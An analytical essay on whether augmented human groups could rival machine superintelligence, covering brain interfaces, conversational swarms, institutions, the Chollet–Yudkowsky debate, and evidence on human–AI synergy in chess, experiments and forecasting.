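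Progress since BrainNet seems to have been slow. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 survey of how faster wireless networks could help the field, still uses BrainNet to illustrate how brains might be connected, alongside proposals for an "Internet of Brains".

### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that brain interfaces would take healthy people far beyond human intelligence.

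Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. In Neuralink's first patient, some of the implant's threads pulled back from the brain, and Popular Science reports that Musk put the share of electrodes still working at 10–15%. In the second patient, the share was 39%. Since then, according to Tesla Mag, the company says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants and the device has caused no serious adverse effects. If independent trials confirm this, the objection will weaken, but a healthy person would still accept some risk for a speed they can get from a mouse.

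Bostrom also argued that eyes and ears already bring in plenty of information, and the bottleneck is how fast the brain can make sense of it. Zheng and Meister's estimate strongly supports him. The senses take in about a hundred million times more information than a person acts on, so an implant that delivered still more would not relieve the bottleneck.

His last objection is that brains, unlike computers, have no common format for exchanging information. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so copying the activity that stands for a concept from one person's brain into another's would probably produce nonsense. The rat and BrainNet experiments avoided this problem by reducing every message to one of two signals whose meaning the experimenters had fixed.

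Zada and colleagues (2024) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record pairs of epilepsy patients during ordinary conversation. A language model turned each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and the researchers learned to match each person's brain activity to those lists. The content of a word appeared in the speaker's brain before the speaker said it, and in the listener's brain soon after. Software can therefore relate the activity of two brains to one shared description, at least for the meanings of words.

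This weakens the objection for reading from brains, but not for writing to them. The listeners understood because they heard speech in a language they knew, so language was already the common format. Nobody has shown that a computer could put the same meaning into a listener's brain without language.

Even a perfect translator would have to know what the speaker meant to send. Boxuan Jiang notes that a speech implant has to distinguish words that someone is trying to say from words that they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. Predictive software can reduce the number of choices a user has to make, but the user must still take time to confirm the message. Without confirmation, people would lose some control over which of their thoughts were treated as statements.

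Skills are even harder to transfer. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors, so it would not suit anyone else exactly. Stimulation might make a learner's practice more effective, but it would not replace it.

Bostrom allowed that a brain might gradually learn to use an implant, so that the implant wouldn't need to understand the brain. The rats provide a little evidence for this. The computer read the patterns from their brains with about 60% accuracy in the first sessions and 65% in later ones. This is a small improvement in telling two patterns apart, and very far from learning a shared language of thought.

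### Conversational swarms

If people can take in only so much information, a group may gain more from selecting it better than from transmitting it faster. Conversation works best among about four to seven people, because in a larger group most members spend nearly all their time listening. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) tested Thinkscape, a system meant to get around this size limit. Three of the paper's four authors work for Unanimous AI, which sells Thinkscape.

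Thinkscape divides a large group into small ones that chat by text, and adds an AI agent to each. The agent picks out important points from its group's discussion and passes them to agents in other groups, which bring them up in conversation there. A good argument can spread to everyone, even though each person talks with only four others and an agent. The designers took the idea from schools of fish, which move together although each fish reacts only to its neighbours. They call the result a conversational swarm.

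In the experiment, groups of about 35 paid participants took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose which of eight images completes a visual pattern. The software split each group into seven subgroups of five and gave them up to four minutes per question. It chose the answer with the strongest support in the conversations. Another 35 people took the test alone. Rosenberg and colleagues also used those people's answers to simulate a vote, in which small groups each chose their most popular answer and the most popular of these became the final answer.

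| Method | Correct answers | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 45.7% | 100 |
| Simulated vote | 64.1% | 115 |
| Conversational swarm | 80.5% | 128 |

They calculated the IQ figures from the spread of individual scores, which had a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The swarm's IQ is therefore 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7)/18.6, or 128. On the harder half of the questions, individuals got 29.5% right and the swarms got 70.1%.

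These differences are large, but the AI agents may not have caused them. The swarm's members could explain their reasoning, while the people in the simulated vote never talked to anyone. On a puzzle like this, one person who sees the pattern can often convince the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. People who guess among eight options are right one time in eight, so a score of 29.5% on the harder questions suggests that about 19% of people had worked out the answer. A random group of five would then include at least one such person about 66% of the time. If that person always convinced the others, and the group guessed whenever nobody knew, it would get about 70% right, the same as the swarm's score, with five people instead of 35 and no AI. Real groups would do somewhat worse, since people who know the answer don't always persuade the others. But the experiment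 needed to compare the swarm with small groups talking on their own, and it didn't.

The simulated vote was also a weak form of voting, because counting votes in two stages loses information. Suppose that 35 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. A single majority vote is right about 89% of the time. If they first vote in seven groups of five, and each group's answer then counts as one vote, the final answer is right about 85% of the time.

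Another weakness is that the statistical tests compare performance question by question. This helps to show that the result wasn't due to a few lucky questions, but it is much weaker evidence that other groups would do as well. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say how many groups they tested.

The phrase "collective superintelligence" in the paper's title is far too strong. About 3% of people score 128 or higher on an IQ test alone, so a random group of 35 should include about one, although none of the 35 people who took this test alone did as well as the swarm. Bostrom uses the term for something far beyond matching a bright individual on one kind of puzzle.

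Two other experiments point in the same direction but are no more conclusive. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The swarm was off by 12%, compared with 25% for the average of separate guesses and 55% for a typical individual. But the test used only one jar, so the swarm gave only one answer, which may have been lucky. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) had groups of 25 to 30 people pick fantasy football players over 11 weeks. The groups did better than 66% of the people who picked alone, which is an improvement on the typical person, but about a third of individuals still did better than the groups.

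The system may also help by making discussion more even. In an earlier test with groups of 48, the gap between the most and least talkative members was 37% smaller than in ordinary group chat. Woolley and colleagues found that groups with more even speaking turns tended to have higher c scores, so this could help even if the agents add nothing else. All of the results on the system come from the company's researchers and their collaborators, and no independent team appears to have replicated the IQ experiment.

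Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the method could connect thousands or even millions of people. But as a group grows, each member sees a smaller share of what the others say. If a million people typed at 10 bits a second, they would produce ten million bits a second, and one reader could take in fewer than one in 200,000 of them. The agents would have to select and summarise what each person saw from the rest of the swarm, leaving almost everything out. A mistake in this process would reach every small group at once, like the errors of a shared assistant. The software would also have to do a larger share of the swarm's thinking as more people joined.

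## Is humanity already a superintelligence?

Companies, markets and governments already link far more people than any brain implant or conversational swarm. Some writers conclude that nobody needs to build a collective superintelligence, because people have been part of one for thousands of years.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued at Harvard in November 2025 that people have already formed superintelligences. The abstract of his talk, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as "the real superintelligences". He calls them this because they can all do things people can't do on their own, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He wants engineers to treat AI as another way of connecting people, and thinks developing it separately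 from people makes it more dangerous and less useful.

One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a system of continual improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. No line worker can learn everything about making a car, so managers had to judge which information about the wider process mattered most. Workers who received it were better able to improve their own part of the job. The group improved by sharing knowledge, without AI or implants.

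Weyl thinks such systems depend on common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. Weyl believes social media have weakened common knowledge. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It’s Social* describes a second talk, in which he cited evidence that people badly misjudge how much violence their political opponents would tolerate. As a remedy, he points to a platform in Taiwan that groups users by viewpoint and highlights posts that opposing groups agree on.

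The emperor story also counts against Weyl, because the crowd acts more foolishly than any onlooker would alone. His examples show that institutions can do some things no individual can, but a superintelligence must be better at nearly everything. He also uses the word "intelligence" differently, caring less about whether a system completes tasks as a person would than whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. A system could do both very well and still be poor at solving problems.

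The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) similarly described corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. In February 2026, an article in The Conversation argued that comparing AI with individuals is a "category error", because human intelligence comes from shared language, institutions and learning over generations. A machine that beats one person at an exam hasn't surpassed humanity, but a machine can be compared with a large organisation by giving both the same problem. The article also describes AI systems as working in isolation, which is out of date now that developers run many AI agents together.

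### What groups do better

AI Impacts gives several reasons why groups outperform individuals. The simplest is aggregation, since ten therapists can see more patients than one. Specialisation lets people make things that none of them could make alone, even a pencil. Members can also correct each other's errors, as in Shaw's 1932 experiment.

Shaw's groups of four also did much better than individuals on the problems that somebody solved, mostly because they found the answer more often. As with the conversational swarms, this may only mean that a group is more likely than one person to include somebody who can find the answer.

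In a 1938 study by Thorndike, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. This is probably because solvers can divide up the clues, while someone making a crossword has to fit each word to the words that cross it.

Large organisations have the same weakness. AISafety.info points out that a company can't play great chess at one second a move, however many people it employs. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have matched Einstein's discovery of general relativity. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly argues that companies are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, but no better than a very able person at other work. Organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter at Target, the American retailer. An employee can react at once, but any cleverness the company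 adds comes from procedures that may have taken months or years to design.

A commenter on the AISafety.info article objected that many ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might work together as one greater mind. This is possible in principle, since people can carry out any computer program by hand. But suppose a superintelligent program needed 10¹⁵ simple steps for each second of thought. If eight billion people each did one step a second, with no delay in passing on the results, they would need about 35 hours to reproduce one second of its thought. The intelligence would be in the program, and the people would only be following its instructions.

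AI Impacts warns that organisations are only a limited guide to digital minds. A fence can keep people in but can't be relied on to contain software, and nobody can easily separate a person's mind into modules and rearrange them. Programmers may also build AI systems that work very differently from a brain, so the limits of human organisations may not apply to machines.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

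François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that such limits do apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that a brain can do little by itself. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and very little knowledge to build on. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems now lies in books, mathematics, computers and science. He predicted that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that this AI would be no more able than any one person to design a better AI alone.

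He added that civilisation has long used its tools to improve its tools, yet its progress has been linear. By his account, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and smarter parts are harder to coordinate. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* makes the related argument that organisations, including their computers, already have superhuman intelligence and actively try to increase it.

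Yudkowsky replied that a single system can surpass everything civilisation has achieved at a task. People spent centuries improving at Go, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the general principle that no single agent can get much further than civilisation. It's weaker evidence about science, because Go has exact rules and a computer can play huge numbers of games quickly, whereas a medical trial may take years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think this difference between Go and science was fundamental, but he said he wasn't making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

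Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated online with guidance from four chess masters. He inferred that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information. One game is little evidence, and chess suits groups badly because each move depends on a longer plan, but the result counts somewhat against the view that a large network can outthink a superior mind.

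Yudkowsky answered the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress by citing the exponential growth of world GDP. But GDP measures production, which also rises with population, so it's a poor measure of problem-solving ability. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

He broadly agreed with Chollet that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he attributed this to bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect within a single unified agent. He noted that people can't copy knowledge into a new brain, so each generation has to learn everything again. Better tools might reduce bureaucracy in an augmented group, but new members would still need years of education.

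Their sharpest disagreement was over Chollet's claim that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for the review bottleneck, a 50-fold speedup would require thinking to take up about 98% of their working time. If they spent half their time waiting for experiments, they would be only about twice as fast. Yudkowsky expected them to switch to smaller, quicker experiments, so the speedup depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. Even doubling the speed of research would contradict Chollet's claim, though it wouldn't amount to an intelligence explosion.

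### Can an outsider find a better move?

Yudkowsky and others have used a stricter test to deny that companies are superintelligent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can never think of a better way for it to achieve its own goals. If a is the strategy the agent chooses and U measures success by the agent's own preferences, then

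E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(s)]

for every strategy s that you can think of, where E stands for the expected value.

A modern chess program meets this standard against an ordinary player. If it moves a pawn where you would have moved a knight, you should conclude that the pawn move is better or that your knight move has a flaw you missed. You can't improve on its choice by studying the board yourself. The program may not be efficient relative to a grandmaster who has hours to think. A fully efficient agent would be as far beyond all of humanity in every domain as the program is beyond you in chess.

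Companies fail this test because outsiders can often see a better move. A company's share price may jump when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake. Those investors couldn't make money by correcting the error, so it continued for years. If any company were fully efficient, a customer could offer it a contract that paid according to the quality of its design for a nuclear plant, and reliably get the best design anyone could imagine.

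Markets do better on a related test, called epistemic efficiency, which requires that you can't predict which way an agent's estimates will be wrong. Hardly anyone can reliably predict that a major company's share price will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. In this narrow domain, a group of people outperforms nearly all individuals. But a share price is only an estimate, and nobody has found a way to use a market to design a nuclear plant.

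A reply beneath the AI Impacts survey points out that efficiency is relative. A company may not be efficient compared with a market, which combines the knowledge of many more people, but a future institution could become efficient compared with the people trying to control it. The eleven researchers could be efficient compared with a lone student but not with a rival laboratory. Anyone who calls a group superintelligent therefore has good reason to name the rival it is being compared with.

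A critic on Arbital's page argued that the test is also too demanding. A system could be dangerous or valuable long before it was better than people at everything, so an organisation that fails the test can still be important. The critic is right about that, but it doesn't support the claim that organisations are already superintelligences.

The test is hard to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no single set of goals. But when people share a goal, they can often describe a better course than the one they are taking together. Two countries in an arms race may both prefer to spend less on weapons, and many of their citizens may know it, yet neither dares to cut back first.

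### The baseline

Whether humanity counts as a superintelligence depends mostly on what it is compared with. Suppose one researcher solves 10 problems a month and the world's best institute solves 5,000. A network of augmented teams that solves 2,000 has 200 times the output of one person, but less than half that of the institute. Weyl would have grounds to call the network superintelligent, but Bostrom would not, because his definition of collective superintelligence requires a system to far outperform any that exists.

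By that definition, today's humanity can't be a collective superintelligence, because it can't exceed itself. But Bostrom remarked that humanity's collective intelligence had grown enormously over history and prehistory, and that it might now be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene (the ice ages).

This history supports the strong reading of the claim, that augmented groups become a superintelligence or match one, better than anything Weyl says about present institutions. Much of the growth came from augmentation in Engelbart's sense, through writing, mathematics and better methods of working together. Bostrom himself includes peer review and the rules of scientific debate among the ways of raising collective intelligence. A future network could therefore surpass today's humanity by as much as we surpass the people of the Pleistocene. But the earlier gains took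 more than 10,000 years and came partly from a roughly thousandfold increase in the world's population.

The history gives much less support to the idea that such a network would match a machine superintelligence. Chollet's argument would support that idea if it were sound, because a machine that could advance only as fast as civilisation would never get far ahead of it. The same bottlenecks would then keep augmented groups from improving explosively. If Yudkowsky is right that machines can escape those bottlenecks, humanity's past achievements don't show that it could keep up with them. A machine could also draw on most of those achievements, since it could use the same books, mathematics and computers that Chollet credits with most of our intelligence.

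## Do people working with machines still outperform machines alone?

An augmented group can keep up with a machine that can use the same books and computers only if its human members still contribute something the machine lacks. Researchers look for this contribution by testing for human–AI synergy, which means that people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. This is a harder test than whether AI helps people. If a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a program 90%, and the doctor using the program 85%, the program has helped the doctor, but patients would do better with the program alone.

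### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people, machines and mixed teams competing under the same rules. In the 1999 game Yudkowsky cited, Kasparov beat a crowd of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move. The game lasted 62 moves over four months, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into one. Nielsen cites it as an example of augmented collective intelligence. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have.

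Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he writes that he responded by asking what would happen if people and computers played as partners. Vinge had suggested in 1993 that such teams be allowed to enter tournaments. Kasparov tried the idea in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov, in which each player used a computer, and they tied 3–3.

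In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster who had computers and a second strong player to help him, and they also finished ahead of the powerful Hydra chess machines. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points above theirs. Under the standard rating formula, a player that much weaker can expect to score

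1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) = 0.3%

of the available points without help.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, based on their own experience or the recommendations of several chess programs. Each explored different lines, and when one found a strong line, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program misjudged, and Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of games on a server for chess programs. In the deciding game, they rejected a move that almost every program ranked first because another move fitted their plan better.

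HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This conclusion rests on one tournament with a four-game final, though people often repeat it as a general law. The winning amateurs were weak only at ordinary chess, and were probably among the best people in the world at getting good moves out of several chess programs, which was the skill the tournament rewarded.

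That skill later lost most of its value. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a chess engine playing alone came first and the best human–computer team came third. That year, Kasparov still said that a well-chosen operator and a machine could beat the best machine. But in his 2017 book, which Collins reviews in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he wrote that machines will be better at chess than unaided humans for the rest of history.

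Correspondence chess should give a human partner the best chance of improving on an engine, because players have days to think about each move. Its international federation allows engines, so nearly every serious competitor is now a human–computer team. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) described his recent win in the 32nd world championship. He won only two more games than he lost, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had won twelve more than he lost. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

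Edwards used to win by finding ideas that were too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. In one game the engines ranked highest a line that kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that was a certain draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead. After neural-network engines arrived, he could still form such plans but rarely gained anything from them. In the world final he spent dozens of moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn. Forcing it one square further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, at which point the rules allow a draw. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. He thinks such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope left for human players.

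The draws show that one human partner now adds hardly more than another. Together with the 2017 result, they suggest that the human contribution to chess is close to zero. They don't prove that people add nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a slightly better team can't show that it is better by winning, and correspondence events don't include engines playing alone for comparison.

### A hundred experiments

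Chess, like Go, might be a special case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for synergy across many kinds of work. It combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most had several conditions, so there were 370 results.

The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Every row except the first compares people working with machines to whichever did better alone, the people or the machines.

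| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

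People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. A loss of 0.23 standard deviations would move a typical performer from the middle of a group to about the 41st percentile.

Combining people with AI worked better for creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, than for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine filling-in that AI does well, so the two can divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. The evidence for synergy in creative work comes from only 34 results, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between creative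 tasks and decisions probably isn't. In the preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues note that about 85% of all the results concerned decisions, so the overall average mostly describes those.

The results also varied widely between experiments, and the experiments may not represent how people use AI at work. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, so they left out tasks that require both.

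### Why the stronger partner matters

The largest difference in the table is between tasks that people did better and tasks that AI did better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments on different tasks, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

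A simple model shows how much depends on handling disagreements. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, and the AI is right with probability a, independently of the person. When they agree, the person keeps that answer. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person picks the right one with probability q. The combination's accuracy is then

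P = ha + q × [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

The formula gives the following figures for the two tasks. They are approximate because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult.

| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that people resolved correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Share needed to match the better partner | 69% | 61% |
| Accuracy if they had resolved every one correctly | 88% | 95% |

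Both tasks therefore offered plenty of room for synergy. The people judging reviews didn't achieve it because they overruled the AI too often when it was right, and they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

The model also shows why synergy tends to shrink as AI improves. Suppose that people are still right about 81% of the birds and still resolve 86% of disagreements correctly, but the AI's accuracy rises from 73% to 95%. The combination is then right about 96% of the time, so the gain over the better partner falls from nine points to one. If the AI reaches 99%, the combination is right only about 97% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The AI is then right in about 96% of disagreements, so the person would have to resolve more than 96% of them correctly to improve on it.

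This matters because the experiments are old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before the meta-analysis's cutoff for papers, so hardly any of the experiments can have used a model that good. By late 2026 the newest are more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since. AI is probably now better than people at many of the tasks where people were better then. If people still used AI in the same way, the average loss today would be larger than the one Vaccaro and colleagues measured.

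People might come to use it differently, though. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most had given participants little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the combination did slightly better on average than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (0.12). In conditions without it, the combination did slightly worse (−0.17). Both figures are uncertain.

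The contrast was clearer where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31. With both, it did better by 0.30, although the margin of error still includes zero. This is probably because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. But no experiment randomly assigned who got feedback, so the difference may be due to something else about those experiments.

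The amateurs of 2005 had this kind of experience, having learned over hundreds of games where their programs went wrong. But people can also learn to defer to the machine. In three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had answer-by-answer data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This removes the loss from wrongly overruling the AI, but the combination can at best match the AI alone unless people also learn where their own judgment is better.

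Dividing the work between people and AI might help more, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Yasseri and colleagues similarly treat complementary strengths as something a team has to achieve by organising who does what and when to rely on the machine.

### Mixed groups in a guessing game

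Most of these experiments paired one person with one AI. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared whole groups and used more recent models.

Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess they received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess so far was passed to the next round as a hint. In human groups a different person played each round, and in AI groups Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In mixed groups a person or the AI was chosen at random to play each round. The people didn't know that some of the hints might come from an AI.

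Mixed groups got the highest scores, averaging 87.8 for the best guess in a round, and AI groups got the lowest, averaging 65.3. Human groups came in between, but they improved sharply towards the end and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so mixing mostly helped groups reach high scores sooner.

The AI hardly ever gave up on a bad hint. In 99% of its rounds in AI groups, it mainly guessed words close to the hint it had received, however poor the hint's score, so it could spend a whole game guessing musical instruments when the answer was "compass". People stayed close to good hints but more often jumped to something unrelated when the hint was poor. In a mixed group, a person's jump could move the search to a better area, which the AI could then explore efficiently.

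The individual scores fit this account. People did about as well in mixed groups as in all-human groups, while the AI did much better with people than with copies of itself. Since the mixed groups outscored the all-human groups, most of their advantage must have come from the rounds the AI played, using hints that people had contributed to.

Part of that contribution came from variety. When Li and colleagues mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had a nearly equal score, the average rose to 72.8. Adding a second model thus produced about a third of the gain over Gemini alone that adding people did. Li and colleagues also tried giving the AI fuller hints and making its guesses more random, but neither helped. They don't report telling it to abandon a hint with a low score, which would have been a more direct remedy.

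This is good evidence of synergy in a group, but people were better than the AI at this task, which is where Vaccaro and colleagues' results would lead us to expect synergy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from June 2025, and developers could probably train a newer one to search more widely. The result may reflect that model's particular blind spot more than a lasting human strength.

Li and colleagues also describe an earlier creative writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, in which AI started ahead of people but its output became less varied over time. Groups of people and AI started lower and gradually improved. If AI output keeps losing variety over long creative projects, people may remain useful in those projects for longer than in short tasks with a single right answer.

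### Forecasting

People and machines still perform similarly at forecasting. Forecasters assign probabilities to events such as elections, and anyone can later check their accuracy.

Human groups had already improved their forecasts through method alone. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive short training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than the average of separate forecasts, and that teams of the best forecasters were 15–30% more accurate than prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. Training and methodology augmented these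 groups in Engelbart's sense.

AI assistants can improve people's forecasts further. In a 2024 trial, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an assistant based on a leading model were 24–28% more accurate than those with an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. An assistant deliberately made overconfident also helped. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made forecasts more alike or the crowd's average forecast less accurate, which is more encouraging than the results on story writing. But the trial compared only groups of people, so it doesn't show whether people with assistants outperform the AI alone.

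Stronger evidence of synergy comes from mathematically combining human and AI forecasts after both are finished. Berger and colleagues describe such gains as well documented when people and AI make their judgments independently. In another 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two AI models the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own. The models became 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the original human and AI forecasts worked better. A 2025 technical report on AIA Forecaster, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that the system was less accurate than prediction market prices, but that combining the two gave better forecasts than the prices alone.

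In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had for the first time won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. One win could owe something to luck, and beating every other entrant isn't the same as beating their combined forecast. Even if a machine reliably beat everybody, people might still add something to its forecasts. Eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, two amateurs with computers still beat the best chess machines, and the human contribution faded only later. The Metaculus result is closer to Kasparov's defeat in 1997 than to an engine's 2017 win in freestyle chess, where people can play with computers. To test whether human forecasters still matter, researchers would have to combine their forecasts with the AI's and see whether the errors shrink.

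### How long could the advantage last?

The arithmetic of averaging gives a condition for human forecasts to remain useful. Suppose that neither people nor the AI are systematically too high or too low, that their typical errors are σₕ and σₐ, and that r is the correlation between those errors. The most accurate weighted average gives the human forecast a weight of

w = (σₐ² − rσₐσₕ) / (σₐ² + σₕ² − 2rσₐσₕ).

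This is positive only if r is less than σₐ/σₕ. A less accurate human can therefore still improve the result if the human's errors differ enough from the AI's.

Suppose that people's typical error is 15 points, the AI's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Combining the two forecasts with the best weight on the human one, 23%, reduces the typical error from the AI's 10 to 9.3. A plain average would be slightly worse than the AI alone, at 10.2. If the AI's error later falls to 5, the best human weight is about 1% and the gain nearly disappears. If people come to rely on the AI in making their own forecasts, the correlation rises and the gain disappears sooner.

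People are likely to stay useful longest where they have information the machine lacks, because their errors then stay different from the machine's. An engineer may have heard that a supplier is about to fail, or a diplomat may have seen how a minister reacted to a proposal. People may also stay useful where someone has to decide what a good result is. The rules of chess fix the goal, so nobody has to choose one for a better engine, but the quality of a story or a city plan depends partly on what its readers or residents want. These are both good reasons to keep people involved, but neither requires them to be very intelligent. The engineer, for example, could just tell the machine about the supplier.

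Evidence for synergy is best for tasks that people still do better than the AI, and for independent forecasts that are combined with suitable weights. It is promising but weaker for creative work, and poor for decisions where a person can overrule a more accurate machine. In chess, the best-documented case, the advantage of human–machine teams had largely disappeared twenty years after a machine beat the world champion. The strong reading requires an advantage that lasts as AI improves, but so far researchers have mostly found advantages that depend on the AI's present weaknesses.

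## Could an augmented group improve as fast as machine intelligence?

If people's advantage over AI depends on AI's present weaknesses, it will last only until developers fix them. To keep up after that, an augmented group would have to improve about as fast as the machines do. In principle it could, because augmented people can design better enhancements, just as better AI systems can help design their successors.

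*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test, called recursive gain, for whether such a loop is working. A system has to help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Getting better tools every year isn't enough to pass. If the eleven researchers spend six months building a better assistant, and with its help still need six months for the next equal improvement, they have made progress but no recursive gain.

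### Good's argument with people in it

In *SRG 4*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, a participant rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with "person" in place of "machine". An ultraintelligent person would far surpass everyone else at every intellectual activity, including improving people, and so could produce still better people, who would leave ordinary people far behind. Another participant thought this version worked as well as the original, with the same caveats.

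People have become better at intelligence tests without an intelligence explosion. Average scores rose by about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century, although this trend, called the Flynn effect, may be ending. At that rate, a gain of one standard deviation (15 points) takes fifty years. Some of the likely causes can raise scores only once. One participant estimated that falling exposure to lead might have added five points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Further declines added little because blood lead levels were already so low.

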